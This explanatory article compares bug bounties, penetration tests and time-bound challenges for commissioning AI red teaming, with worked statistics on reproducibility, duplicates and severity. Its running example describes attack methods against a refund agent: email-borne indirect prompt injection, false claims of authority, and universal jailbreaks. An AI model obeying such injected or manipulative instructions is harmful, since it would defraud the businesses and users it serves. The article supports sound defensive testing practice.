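# Bug Bounties, Penetration Tests and Time-Bound Challenges for AI Red Teaming

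## The three ways to commission AI red teaming

AI red teaming tests an AI system by deliberately trying to make it fail. The failure may involve security, such as a leak of private data, or safety, such as an abusive answer or bad advice. Companies do some of this work with their own staff and hire outsiders for the rest in three main ways: a standing bug bounty, a penetration test (pentest) by a small paid team, or a challenge in which many testers compete for a fixed period.

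A retailer about to release a customer-service agent might want outsiders to attack the agent before fraudsters do. The agent is a language model connected to the company's other software. It reads customers' emails, looks up their orders and issues refunds up to a set sum without asking anyone. A consultancy may offer the retailer three people for two weeks at a fixed fee. A bounty platform may offer a large crowd of researchers who are paid only when they find something, and another firm may propose a contest with a prize and a closing date. All three may call their offer red teaming, but the retailer would get something different from each.

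Here the retailer is the commissioner, the organisation that pays for the test and decides what testers may attack. It records that decision in a scope, which lists the systems and kinds of failure that testers may target and that it will accept reports about. A finding is a reported failure that the commissioner accepts as valid under its rules.

### What can go wrong with the agent

Sellers and laboratories usually divide failures into security and safety. *AI Systems Testing*, a customer guide from HackerOne, which runs a bounty platform and also sells pentests, puts technical manipulation by an outside attacker under security and harmful, biased or unreliable output under safety. It would be a security failure if the retailer's agent told one customer when another customer's parcel will arrive, and a safety failure if it answered a complaint about a late parcel with an insult.

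The line between security and safety is not firm. HackerOne counts a bypassed access control as a security issue, but private information leaked through a hallucination (a confident invention by the model) as a safety issue. A customer who receives a stranger's address cannot tell which of the two has happened, so a scope written in terms of outcomes is safer. HackerOne's *AI Bug Bounty*, a guide to running such programmes, suggests stating that the assistant should not reach other users' data or change the current user's account. Our retailer could not use that wording unchanged, because its agent's job is to issue refunds, and a refund changes the account. The retailer would have to specify which refunds the agent must never issue.

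Two kinds of attack appear in nearly all rules for AI testing. A jailbreak is user input that gets a model to produce what its rules forbid, as when a shopper coaxes the retailer's agent into writing a rude limerick about the retailer. A universal jailbreak is one method that works across a wide range of forbidden requests. In indirect prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material that the system reads, such as an email, and these make the system act against its user. For example, an employee of the retailer might ask the agent to summarise the morning's emails, one of which contains a hidden instruction to describe every customer as delighted. The summary would then be wrong even though the employee typed nothing unusual.

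Commissioners pay on different terms for jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker, and indirect injections, in which the user is the victim. OpenAI (2026) opened a public Safety Bug Bounty in March that accepts reports of third-party text hijacking a user's agent. It excluded jailbreaks and gave rude language as an example of a result it would not reward.

### Four questions

The offers the retailer has received differ in who may test, how long testing lasts, what triggers payment, and what the commissioner has at the end.

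The simplest arrangement is a vulnerability disclosure programme (VDP), a published channel and set of rules for reporting flaws, with no promise of payment. Anyone may test for as long as the policy stands, and the commissioner receives whatever reports arrive. *Binding Operational Directive 20-01* (2020), from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), is a detailed specification. It required federal agencies to publish policies that list the systems in scope, the permitted kinds of testing and where to send reports, and that allow reporters to stay anonymous. Agencies could not restrict testing to people they had vetted, and they had to promise not to pursue legal action over good-faith research, which is the core of a safe harbour. For an AI product, the promise should also protect testers' accounts, since a tester who uses an ordinary login can lose it for doing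 what the commissioner wanted.

The retailer may already have a VDP for its website, but a policy written for software flaws may not cover a misbehaving model. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026) that researchers who find jailbreaks in the leading models still lack a safe and reliable way to tell the developers. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and AI Security Institute have suggested principles for such channels. According to Professional Security, they call the unpaid version a Safeguard Bypass Disclosure Programme and the paid version a Safeguard Bypass Bounty Programme.

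A bug bounty is an offer, with no closing date, to pay outside researchers for each valid finding. It is often open to the public, though CISA notes that some organisations admit only selected researchers. The commissioner pays only when it accepts a report, so a researcher who spends a month on the agent and finds nothing earns nothing. The commissioner receives a series of separate findings and has to check, rank, de-duplicate and route the reports as they come in. This triage can be a lot of work. CISA warned agencies that rewards attract people who would not otherwise look, and that they may also increase the number of poor submissions.

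In a penetration test, the commissioner pays a small team a fixed fee to test an agreed target by an agreed method and write a report. The fee does not depend on how many flaws the team finds. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a paper on outside assessment of AI companies, describes the practice as hiring skilled people to probe a system as real attackers would, with permission and under control. Published standards such as SP 800-115, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), codify the method. The report explains what the testers examined and how, which a collection of bug bounty reports does not.

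In a time-bound challenge, many testers pursue stated objectives during a fixed window, usually for prizes. Entry may be open or by invitation. Prizes go to testers who reach an objective, and sometimes only to the first. If the commissioner logs the attempts, it can end up with a record of many people trying the same tasks, including their failures. HackerOne and the training company Hack The Box ran a ten-day challenge in September 2025, and Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess (2025) analysed its logs in *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls*. Of 504 registrants, 217 solved at least one of the 11 tasks. Of those 217, 96 opened the last task but failed to solve it. A bug bounty would not have produced that second figure, because people do not report failed attempts. A retailer could learn about its own agent by making it the target, but the targets in this contest were exercises written for it,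 so the figures describe the players better than they describe any product.

### Two meanings of red teaming

All three paid formats count as AI red teaming in the broad sense given at the start. A security consultant might object, because red teams have historically played a particular opponent. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the term to a Prussian war game of 1812 in which red pieces stood for the enemy. Americans later used it in Cold War simulations of the Soviet Union, and in the 1980s the US National Security Agency adopted the idea to test classified computer systems.

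NIST's glossary uses *red team* in this sense, for an authorised group that emulates a potential adversary's attack on an organisation in order to improve its defences. Arora's *Pentesting V. Red Teaming V. Bug Bounty*, a post for the security firm NCC Group, adds stealth. Pentesters look for as many weaknesses as they can find, whereas a red team pursues one objective and stays hidden for as long as possible, partly to learn whether the organisation's defenders notice. If the retailer hired this kind of red team, the team might get in through a careless employee and never interact with the agent. The most useful finding in its report could be how many days passed before anyone raised the alarm.

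NIST's *artificial intelligence red-teaming* entry describes a structured effort to find flaws, "often in a controlled environment and in collaboration with developers of AI". The definition doesn't require a particular adversary or secrecy.

Majumdar and his colleagues complain that AI red teaming has shrunk to a hunt for flaws in single models, when it should question the whole system and the assumptions behind it. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) compares 99 papers on AI red teams with 69 on conventional ones. All of the AI papers reported a team exploiting an AI component, while none of the conventional papers did. But none of the AI papers reported a preparation stage before the engagement, which is when a conventional team agrees its rules with the client. The gap is wide enough to take seriously, although papers are an imperfect guide to practice,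 since a commercial team that agrees careful rules has little reason to publish them.

Sinha and colleagues conclude that AI red teaming and conventional security testing should merge, because attackers take the easiest way in, whether through the model or through ordinary software. They also set out the opposing view, that AI systems are fundamentally different from other software and need their own disclosure centres and bounty rules. The case for merging is strong for an agent that issues refunds, because a thief might persuade the model to make a payment or exploit refund software that never checks whether the order exists, and the retailer would lose the same amount either way.

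*Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) treats a red-team scenario as a pentest finding once it shows a feasible route for an attacker and links the resulting behaviour to a breach of the system's objectives. A refund for goods nobody bought would meet that test, but the rude limerick probably wouldn't. On this view, a pentest is incomplete if it examines only the infrastructure and ignores how the model can be influenced.

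### One seller's scheme

HackerOne's guide sorts the company's offers in a way that fits the four questions fairly well.

| HackerOne's name | Who tests | How long | What triggers payment | What the commissioner receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add-on AI pentest | 1 to 5 vetted application pentesters | Typically 2 weeks | Not stated | Findings and method within the report on a wider application pentest |
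| Standalone AI pentest | 1 to 5 vetted pentesters | Typically 2 weeks | Not stated | A report for auditors, with vulnerabilities, fixes and the compliance frameworks they bear on |
| AI bug bounty | The whole HackerOne community | Continuous | Validated results | A stream of triaged findings, with trends |
| AI red teaming | Tens to hundreds of selected AI specialists | 15 or 30 days | Results, within an agreed threat model | A report on the threat model, the failures and the successful jailbreaks |

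These are a vendor's descriptions of its own products. HackerOne puts its whole community at more than 2 million researchers, but that figure is a poor guide to how many will look at the retailer's agent. *H1 AI Red Teaming (AIRT)*, HackerOne's page on its red-teaming product, gives a lower figure of over a thousand researchers who focus on AI. The same page shows that the 15 or 30 days cover only the attack. About a week of scoping comes before and about a week of reporting after, with threat modelling and the selection of testers in between, so a retailer with a launch date should allow at least a month for the shorter version.

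In this scheme, "AI red teaming" names one of four products. Under the four questions, it is a time-bound challenge, because many invited testers pursue agreed objectives within a set period. Its payment is closer to that of a bounty, since HackerOne recommends a fixed reward for each safety objective a tester reaches, whereas many contests offer a prize to the winner. The label's use has also varied. Security Informed, a trade publication, earlier reported that HackerOne's AI red teaming could take the form of a pentest, a security assessment or a bug bounty. A HackerOne article on the site of the reseller Carahsoft is titled "AI Red Teaming Challenge".

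In *How to Choose the Right AI Testing Approach*, a post on HackerOne's site, Bozdemir recommends using red teaming and a bounty together for an agent that uses tools. HackerOne sells both, but sellers are not the only ones who suggest combining formats. *Frontier AI Auditing* also treats bounties as a complement to formal pentests.

### Classifying by the answers

Public bodies are no more consistent than vendors in how they use these terms. CISA's directive of 2 September 2020 describes a VDP as distinct from a bug bounty. A White House budget office memorandum issued the same day counts bug bounties and pentests as parts of a VDP, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity*. CISA's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy (VDP) Platform Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) describes a bug bounty as an "event" whose duration each agency decides.

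"Bounty" is the least informative label. OpenAI (2025) invited vetted researchers to a "bug bounty" on biological and chemical safety, with an application deadline, a fixed start date for testing and a main prize for the first universal jailbreak. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) followed the same pattern, with one main prize for the first person to succeed. Both were time-bound challenges, despite their names. In July, OpenAI (2026) announced that the programme would become ongoing and private, which makes it a bug bounty with restricted entry, though its name stayed nearly the same.

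The retailer would run into this problem as soon as it looked for rules to copy. If it used the terms of the earlier OpenAI programmes for its standing bounty because they were labelled "bounty", it would promise nothing to the second researcher who broke the agent, who would then have little reason to report how they did it.

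## What counts as a valid finding

If the retailer opens a standing bounty on its refund agent, it has to decide in advance which failures it will pay for. This matters less in a pentest, where the fee is fixed and the retailer can ignore weak findings. A bounty pays for each valid finding, so the researcher wants a doubtful report accepted and the retailer wants it rejected. Publishing the criteria for a valid finding before anyone starts work prevents many of these disputes.

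The test also protects the staff who read the reports. On 1 October 2026 Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities in its open-source bounty. According to Help Net Security's *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (2026), Google blamed a rise in automated submissions, the vast majority of them invalid. Google's *Expanding Transparency*, a post about its main bounty programme, says there are 15 times as many duplicate reports as in 2023 and the average report is three times as long as it used to be, because researchers now use AI agents to find and write up flaws. These programmes already had rules on validity, so a definition alone will not keep bad reports out. But a retailer that cannot reject a bad report in a few minutes will be worse off than Google.

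### Reproducibility

A triager checks a report about ordinary software by repeating the steps, which usually work again if the flaw is real. But a language model's output is partly random, so the same message can produce a refusal on one try and an improper refund on the next.

Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, a 2024 review of its first year of rewards for flaws in generative AI, describes the difficulty of verifying failures that don't recur reliably. When staff could not repeat a failure, they could not tell whether they had made a mistake, the report was wrong, or the failure happened only about once in a hundred tries. Closely related models could respond differently, and a failure could disappear and come back as Google retuned a model. Even so, about one in six of the 140 or more reports led a product team to act, about the same rate as in Google's wider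 programme.

OpenAI's public Safety Bug Bounty accepts a report that an outsider's text hijacked a user's agent only if the behaviour is reproducible "at least 50% of the time".

Suppose the retailer adopts this rule, and a researcher reports that an instruction hidden in an email made the agent refund an order nobody had returned. The retailer would reject the report if the attack worked in only 1 of 20 tries, or 5%. Bad luck is unlikely to explain that result, because an attack that really worked half the time would have about a 1 in 50,000 chance of succeeding at most once in 20 tries.

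A company might regret rejecting a report of an email attack that wins a refund only 5% of the time. If the tries are independent, a thief who sends the email 20 times has a 64% chance of at least one refund, and one who sends it 1,000 times can expect about 50. Sending email costs almost nothing, so the thief doesn't need a reliable attack.

The rule makes more sense given the work a triager must do to reproduce a failure. A triager needs 59 tries to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs 5% of the time, but only five for one that occurs half the time. So the threshold mainly limits the work of checking, and it is a poor measure of harm.

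A success-rate threshold is also incomplete without a number of tries, which OpenAI's announcement did not give. An attack that works exactly half the time will succeed fewer than 10 times in about 41% of sets of 20 tries. One success in 20 tries is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.1% to 25%.

*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls the 50% threshold far too high because some flaws could do great damage even if they worked only once. The post also quotes a softer rule from the programme's terms, under which OpenAI accepts "partial or probabilistic exploits" with a high impact if the researcher can show that the result was not a fluke. The refund might qualify under this rule. The retailer could avoid the ambiguity by setting lower thresholds for costlier failures. For example, it could set a threshold of 5% for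 an improper refund and 50% for a wrong delivery date, each over a stated number of tries.

### Four kinds of finding

A reproducibility rule helps little until the commissioner knows what the researcher is claiming. Reports on AI systems contain at least four kinds of claim, which need different evidence.

A breach of data or permissions is the easiest finding to judge. If the agent shows one customer another customer's address, the retailer can check this against its own access rules. One confirmed case proves that the breach is possible, though the retailer will want to reproduce it to fix it.

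A single forbidden output is one prohibited answer to one prompt, such as a rude limerick. The triager can verify it by reading it, but setting a bounty is hard because one output doesn't show how often the agent will repeat the behavior. It might insult one in five customers, or it might never do so again.

Someone who reports a universal jailbreak claims much more. Nobody can test the method on every forbidden request, so the commissioner picks a sample. In the April 2026 version of its biology programme, OpenAI required a single prompt that would get answers to all five of its set questions from a clean chat, without triggering moderation. Requiring all five answers also tests reliability. If a prompt works on each question half the time, independently, it will succeed on all five in a single run about 3% of the time. At 80% per question, that rises to about a third. But a researcher can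 keep rerunning the same prompt until it succeeds, so the rules should limit attempts or require a log of them.

The remaining kind of finding is a measured failure rate that contradicts the model's documentation. A single failure can't establish this unless the documented claim is that the failure never happens. Suppose the retailer publicly claims that its agent issues improper refunds in at most 1% of some class of requests. One failure in 20 tries doesn't refute the claim, because at a true rate of 1%, at least one failure would occur by chance about 18% of the time. Five failures in 100 tries is also a 5% failure rate, but a result at least that bad would occur by chance only about 0.3% of the time.

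The requests also have to be a fair sample of the class, so a researcher who tries hundreds of phrasings can't report only the ones that worked.

### Generative Red Team 2

The fullest trial of documentation as the standard for a valid finding took place in August 2024 at DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas. Participants tested OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, together with WildGuard, a second model that filters harmful requests and answers. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) reports that 495 people took part over two days and submitted 200 reports. The organisers called this time-bound challenge a bug bounty and paid out $7,400 of the $10,000 available.

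Participants had to show a flaw, which the rules defined as unexpected behaviour outside the model's stated intent and scope. To state that intent, the organisers wrote a new model card, a document describing what a model is for and how well it performs. They deliberately made its claims too ambitious to be true. A panel from the Allen Institute and the UL Research Institutes judged whether each reported problem was important, was supported by the data, and contradicted the documentation.

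The panel sent most reports back at the first stage because the flaw was insignificant. Most often, the participant had shown another instance of a known type of failure without evidence that it was systematic. The panel responded on the first day by adding a second reward level, with $50 for an interesting single prompt and $500 for a systematic failure. Participants found that they could mass-produce jailbreaks at $50 each, so the panel withdrew the smaller reward for jailbreaks by the end of that day.

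One security engineer's results suggest that the $50 level was still worth having. He first submitted single jailbreaks, and objected when the panel rejected them and again when it changed the rules. After several conversations with the panel, he submitted evidence of systematic failures and earned $2,350 in total, almost a third of all the money paid. McGregor and colleagues believe he would have given up without the early $50 payments. They recommend basing the rules on systematic failures while keeping a limited reward for single examples.

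According to its model card, OLMo supported all common uses, which could include legal advice. A policy researcher showed that the model readily gave such advice and that some of it was false. The organisers changed the card to rule out that use but did not change the model. That is a reasonable result if users read model cards, although the people most likely to rely on bad legal advice may be the least likely to read them.

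Two features of the set-up affect how far a commissioner can copy it. The organisers' software recorded every prompt and response, so participants could not report only the model's failures, and spot checks found reports whose arguments did not match their data. The organisers also discovered during the event that they had made the filter more permissive than they intended. When WildGuard flagged a request, the system asked OLMo again with an added instruction to refuse, instead of returning a fixed refusal, which would have been safer. Many reports reflected that setting, which participants could not see. It was still right to test claims about the whole system rather than the model alone, because users interact with the whole system.

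The people who ran the event wrote this account, and the documentation's unusually ambitious claims made flaws easier to find than a careful company's claims would. The account is still good evidence about the work of judging reports. McGregor and colleagues compare each decision to a small peer review, and they had lawyers and other specialists available for 200 reports from a fairly uniform group of participants. A retailer would have fewer experts and might get more unusual reports.

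### What vendors' policies accept

Few companies publish rules as detailed as these. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, looked for the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors listed by Gartner, a market research firm. They checked each vendor's website, bounty platforms and web search results. They found no reporting channel at 96 vendors (36%). About 40% ran a paid bounty, 16% ran an unpaid VDP, and the rest offered little more than an email address. Only 48 vendors (18%) mentioned AI flaws, and a few of those said they would not accept reports of them.

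Piao and colleagues then counted how often those policies placed each type of flaw in or out of scope. The denominators are small because each includes only the policies that took a position on that type of flaw.

| Type of flaw | In scope | Policies taking a position | Share in scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 9 | 100% |
| Actions beyond the user's authority | 8 | 8 | 100% |
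| Model extraction (copying a model or its parameters) | 9 | 10 | 90% |
| Data poisoning (corrupting training data) | 6 | 7 | 86% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 14 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 22 | 45% |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 11 | 27% |
| Hallucination | 1 | 7 | 14% |

Three of 264 AI vendors, about 1%, explicitly said they accept jailbreak reports, so it would be wrong to put the share at 27%. A vendor whose policy doesn't mention AI won't necessarily refuse reports of AI flaws. Piao and colleagues note that Cursor, which makes a coding tool, had fixed a prompt injection flaw despite having such a policy.

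The numbers are small, but there is a clear pattern. Vendors accept flaws that they can describe as a breach of data or permissions, but are reluctant to accept complaints about what the model wrote. When explaining exclusions, eight vendors cited a lack of demonstrable impact, seven said that the model was behaving as expected, and five cited poor reproducibility.

The data run to August 2025 and are out of date in at least one important case. Piao and colleagues listed OpenAI among vendors that took AI reports only through an unpaid side channel, but since March 2026 OpenAI has had a public programme that pays for some of these reports.

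### Google's and OpenAI's programmes

Google opened a dedicated AI Vulnerability Reward Program in October 2025. It covers attacks that change a victim's account or data, leak sensitive information without the user's approval, steal a model's parameters or persistently manipulate a victim's AI environment. It also covers some kinds of phishing, unauthorised access to features and denial of service. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, an attack that changes a victim's account or data earns up to $20,000 in a flagship product such as Search or the Gemini apps, and up to $15,000 in a standard one. A leak of sensitive data earns up to $15,000 in either, and the limit for Google's remaining products is $10,000. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* gives a higher maximum, which presumably includes bonuses.

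Google's bounty program excludes prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues, SecurityWeek reports. Yet it pays for attacks that change somebody's account, and a hidden instruction is an obvious way to make an agent do that. These rules are consistent if the exclusion covers content and the reward depends on the outcome. On that reading, an injection that makes an assistant write nonsense would earn nothing, but one that makes it delete the user's files could earn the top reward.

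OpenAI's public Safety Bug Bounty also focuses on agents. Besides hijacking, it covers agents that take disallowed actions at scale on OpenAI's own website, other harmful agent behaviour where the harm is plausible and material, leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information, and ways around account restrictions. Other flaws may qualify case by case if they lead directly to user harm and OpenAI can take a specific step to fix them. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* reports a maximum reward of $7,500 for severe, consistently reproducible problems reported with clear recommendations for fixing them. Actual payments may be much lower. According to the Effective Altruism Forum post, the programme's page showed six rewarded reports and an average recent payout of $250, the minimum.

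The larger rewards in the news come from OpenAI's separate security programme. In November, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that the programme's base reward was up to $100,000 for exceptional critical vulnerabilities. A researcher who finds a leak therefore has good reason to describe it as a security flaw, and OpenAI's staff may move reports between the two programmes.

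Google has announced that it will automatically publish reports submitted to its main programme from 1 December 2026 if they earn $10,000 or more, once it has fixed the flaw and at least 30 days have passed. Google did not specify whether this includes AI reports. If it does, researchers will be able to read examples of accepted reports, which could make validity easier to predict. McGregor and colleagues found that their participants needed such examples.

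### The dispute over jailbreaks

Both companies exclude jailbreaks from these public programmes. Google gives four reasons, some stronger than others. Three come from its 2024 review and one from the launch of the new programme.

Google's review started from the premise that a jailbreak typically affects only the user's own session, which makes its impact hard to assess. This justifies excluding most jailbreaks, such as the limerick, but not those that affect other people. If a customer talks the retailer's agent into a refund, the retailer bears the loss, and a model that helps someone build a weapon puts others at risk. Google (2023) had already excluded harmful answers that were available elsewhere online, which removes many trivial cases but still leaves those where a model gives real help with something dangerous.

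A more practical objection to rewarding individual jailbreaks is that duplicates are hard to recognize. Google rewards the first person to report a flaw, but two prompts with no words in common may exploit the same weakness. At Generative Red Team 2, even a $50 reward brought in more single-prompt jailbreaks than the panel wanted to pay for, which supports Google's position.

Google also argued that a model may have an infinite number of jailbreaks and that fully mitigating them may be impossible. Piao and colleagues quote OpenAI's similar view that model security issues are not "standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly". Both companies may be right, but ordinary software doesn't run out of flaws either, and companies still pay for reports of them because each repair makes the product a little safer. The disagreement is over whether blocking one jailbreak makes the next one harder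 to find. Anthropic runs a standing bounty for universal jailbreaks on the assumption that it does.

The fourth premise is about how content problems are fixed. *How we're securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025) directs content complaints to the feedback function inside each product, which records the user's context and the model version. Google's safety teams need this information for long-term training across the whole model. On this view, a content report is one data point among many, and it makes little sense to pay for it separately. But whether a report comes with these records depends on the tools a programme uses. The organisers at DEF CON logged every exchange, and a commissioner that gives researchers a test account can do the same.

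A common counterargument is that jailbreaks can qualify for payment if the commissioner defines a narrow objective in advance. OpenAI's conduct supports this. It excludes jailbreaks from its public Safety Bug Bounty but runs private campaigns on certain types of harm. In July 2026, it raised the reward for a universal jailbreak in its biology programme from $25,000 to $50,000, more than six times the maximum reward in the public programme.

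The objective has most of the benefits its supporters claim. OpenAI settled the question of impact when it chose the subject, and its staff don't have to argue over what counts as harmful because the five questions are set. Duplicates don't matter when only the first success wins the main prize, as in the April version. But if an ongoing programme pays several people for breaking the same model, OpenAI has to decide whether the second method is new.

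The drawback is that the objective covers much less. A method that works on four questions out of five might be nearly as dangerous, but any reward for it is at OpenAI's discretion, and a method that works in another field earns nothing. OpenAI also vets applicants and binds them to secrecy, so outsiders cannot check whether the questions were a fair sample. The objective also does not show that OpenAI can fix what people find. OpenAI is paying to learn whether its safeguards hold against a particular threat, which is very valuable in biology but probably worth very little for mildly offensive text.

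In the 2024 review, Google proposed grants for selected researchers to study some of the jailbreaks it would not reward, partly to work out how to rate their impact and recognise duplicates. A grant pays for research regardless of the results, so Google could offer one before deciding what counted as a valid jailbreak report.

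## Bug bounties

Once the retailer has decided which failures it will pay for, it can publish its rules and open the bounty. Suppose a researcher reports that an instruction hidden in an email makes the agent refund an order nobody returned. The retailer then has to reproduce the failure, check whether someone else reported it first, rate its severity, pay the researcher, fix the problem and test the fix. Software companies have followed these steps for years, but most of them are harder with a language model.

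### Submission and reproduction

A bug report on ordinary software can name a version and list the steps to reproduce the bug, but a report on a model should also include the whole conversation, because earlier messages affect later answers. Microsoft asks for the conversation's ID in *Copilot Bounty Program*, the rules of a public bounty on its AI assistant. Researchers get the ID by typing a short command into the chat, and staff can then presumably look up what the model wrote instead of relying on the researcher's account.

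The model may change before anyone reads the report. Microsoft pays only for flaws that can be reproduced on the latest version, so a researcher can lose the reward if an update arrives while the report is waiting. HackerOne advises commissioners to freeze non-critical updates while researchers are testing. That is practical for a month, but a retailer with a standing bounty will not leave its agent unchanged for years. It could instead keep each old version for a few months, so that triagers can test the one the researcher attacked.

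Luck can also affect who gets paid. In its bounty for ordinary security flaws, Anthropic rewards only the first report it receives, and only if staff can fully reproduce it. If an attack works one time in five and a triager tries it five times, all five tries will fail about a third of the time. The first researcher would then earn nothing, and the reward could go to someone who reported the same flaw a day later. The retailer should therefore reopen the earlier report if a later one confirms it.

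### When two attacks are the same flaw

Two reports on ordinary software describe the same flaw if they lead to the same faulty code. Anthropic's security bounty follows this principle by paying a single reward for several vulnerabilities with one underlying cause. But nobody can trace a language model's flaw to a faulty line of code. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, explains that flaws in these models are often harder to identify precisely because data, rather than a programmer's logic, shape the models.

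If the retailer identified duplicate attacks by comparing their wording, it would pay too often. Suppose one customer gets a refund by claiming to be the store manager and another by claiming to be the store manager's mother. Both messages work because the agent accepts claims of authority, but the retailer would reward them separately, along with any later message that claimed a different identity.

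Comparing results has the opposite fault, because it can treat different attacks as duplicates. The hidden email instruction also produces an improper refund, but by a different method, and the retailer needs to know about both. HackerOne recommends its fixed rewards for safety failures because many methods can trigger the same failure, and gives the example of $250 for a prompt that produces an image containing blood. A fixed reward sets the amount, but the commissioner still has to decide whether a tenth method of producing such an image earns another $250.

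A better test is whether the fix for one attack also stops the other. Suppose a second researcher hides an instruction in the comments box of a returns form. If the retailer responds to the first report by filtering emails, the form attack still works and deserves its own reward. If it instead makes the refund software check that the warehouse has received the goods, both attacks fail and the second report is a duplicate. The number of flaws thus depends on the fix the retailer chooses. The test also needs a limit, because a retailer that switched off refunds altogether could call every refund attack a duplicate.

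Researchers may go unpaid for reporting a flaw because the company is already planning a fix they don't know about. In May 2026, Anthropic warned that it was working on a broad fix for ways to bypass the permission prompts in Claude Code, its programming tool, and would probably close new reports as duplicates if the fix covered them. Microsoft may refuse a reward for any category of flaw if it is already investigating a broad mitigation. Both companies have a reasonable case, because they would otherwise keep paying for reports of a problem they already understand. Anthropic's approach is fairer to researchers because the company named the affected area in advance.

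Microsoft's *Bounty Program Guidelines* (version dated 20 November 2026) also partly addresses the duplicates problem. The first eligible report gets the bounty, but Microsoft may pay something for a duplicate that adds information it didn't have. The retailer would do well to copy this, because the report about the returns form may be what persuades it to repair the refund software, and a strict first-report rule would pay nothing for that report.

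### Severity and payment

Bug bounties usually pay according to severity. Microsoft's Copilot programme offers $30,000 for a critical code injection flaw, $20,000 for one rated important and $5,000 for a moderate one. Reports that Microsoft considers incomplete earn a tenth as much. Researchers are tempted to submit unfinished work because only the first to report a flaw can expect the full reward, but the lower payment gives them a reason to complete it.

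These ratings suit breaches of data or permissions, but companies have no agreed way to rate a jailbreak. This mattered in June 2026, when Amazon researchers got Anthropic's new model, Claude Fable 5, to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the US government responded with export controls, and the company suspended access for all users. Anthropic then found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and argued that the jailbreak had enabled only routine defensive work. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the evidence is relevant because a jailbreak adds little danger if an attacker can get the same help elsewhere.

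Anthropic has since published a draft severity scale for cyber jailbreaks, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Staff score how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how little effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily others could obtain it. They add the scores to get a level from 0 to 4, with each level several times more serious than the one below. They may raise this level but not lower it. If the jailbreak gives an attacker nothing new, the level is 0 and the scoring stops.

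The same jailbreak can therefore become less serious over time. Anthropic's example is a model that someone jailbreaks into finding Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. This would have been a serious result before anyone else could find the flaw, but every scanner now detects it, so the same output would rate 0. A commissioner that pays by such a scale should rate each report as of the day it arrives, so that it can't save money by triaging slowly.

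The scale would also be an awkward basis for payment because of how it scores availability. A method that is already public gets the full score, while one that a trusted reporter keeps secret can score zero. That makes sense for judging danger, but it could lower the reward for a researcher who behaved well.

Most organizations that run bug bounties make the final decision on payment. Microsoft lets a researcher request one new review within 30 days of a decision, and a researcher who sets a deadline for the fix forfeits the bounty. Anthropic may pay $100 for a report to its security bounty program if the report only leads the company to describe a risk in its documentation.

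### Repair and retest

The retailer can best fix the improper refund outside the model. If the refund software doesn't issue a refund until the warehouse has logged the returned goods, a clever instruction to the model makes no difference. A tester can check this safeguard much as they would in any other program.

No such check exists when the failure is in what the model writes. The company can retrain the model or add a classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests or answers. Anthropic chose a classifier for the Fable 5 jailbreak and said it blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. In the remaining cases, Anthropic wrote, the model might give information too vague to help an attacker. It also acknowledged that the new classifier flagged more harmless requests during routine programming.

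That announcement covers much of what a retest should measure: the success rate of the original attack, a judgement of what still gets through, and the burden on honest users. A 99% block rate is impressive for an attack that takes a day to mount, but less so for one as easy to repeat as the hidden email. Its value also depends on what the attacker gains from a success and whether anyone notices the failed attempts.

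A short retest can mislead, because an email attack that works only 5% of the time will often win no refund in 20 tries, even if the repair did nothing. To be 95% confident that the success rate is now below 1%, the retailer would need 299 tries in a row with no refund. It should also test new wordings, since a filter may block little besides the researcher's email. The researcher who found the attack is a good person to write them, and the retailer should pay for that work separately.

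Even then, the repair holds only for the version the retailer tested. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, reported that 0DIN, a firm that runs a jailbreak bounty, tested known jailbreaks and found 130 that worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. The firm has an interest in showing that jailbreaks survive, and Hall called the last figure a minimum because Anthropic suspended the model before testing was complete. Still, the counts show progress and a reason to keep old findings. The retailer can store every accepted attack and rerun them all before each release, which will catch old failures that return, though not new ones.

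The retailer can therefore claim only that its fix stops a particular attack at a stated rate in a stated version of the agent. A check in the refund software lets it make a stronger claim.

### What researchers choose to attack

Bounty researchers choose what to work on. Suppose the retailer adopts HackerOne's suggested minimum rewards of $5,000 for a critical report and $200 for a minor one. Finding a way to leak every customer's address might take 40 hours on average, and getting the agent to insult someone might take five. Looking for leaks then earns $125 an hour and looking for insults $40. Once competition has made about two thirds of the leak reports duplicates, the return on leaks falls to roughly $40 an hour, and a researcher who cares only about money will turn to insults.

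A high reward therefore attracts many researchers to the same kind of flaw. The retailer gets a thorough search for leaks and pays for only one report of each, while the other researchers earn nothing. Perhaps nobody looks for insults, although far more customers might encounter one. Raising the reward for insults helps only if the retailer is willing to pay for many reports of them.

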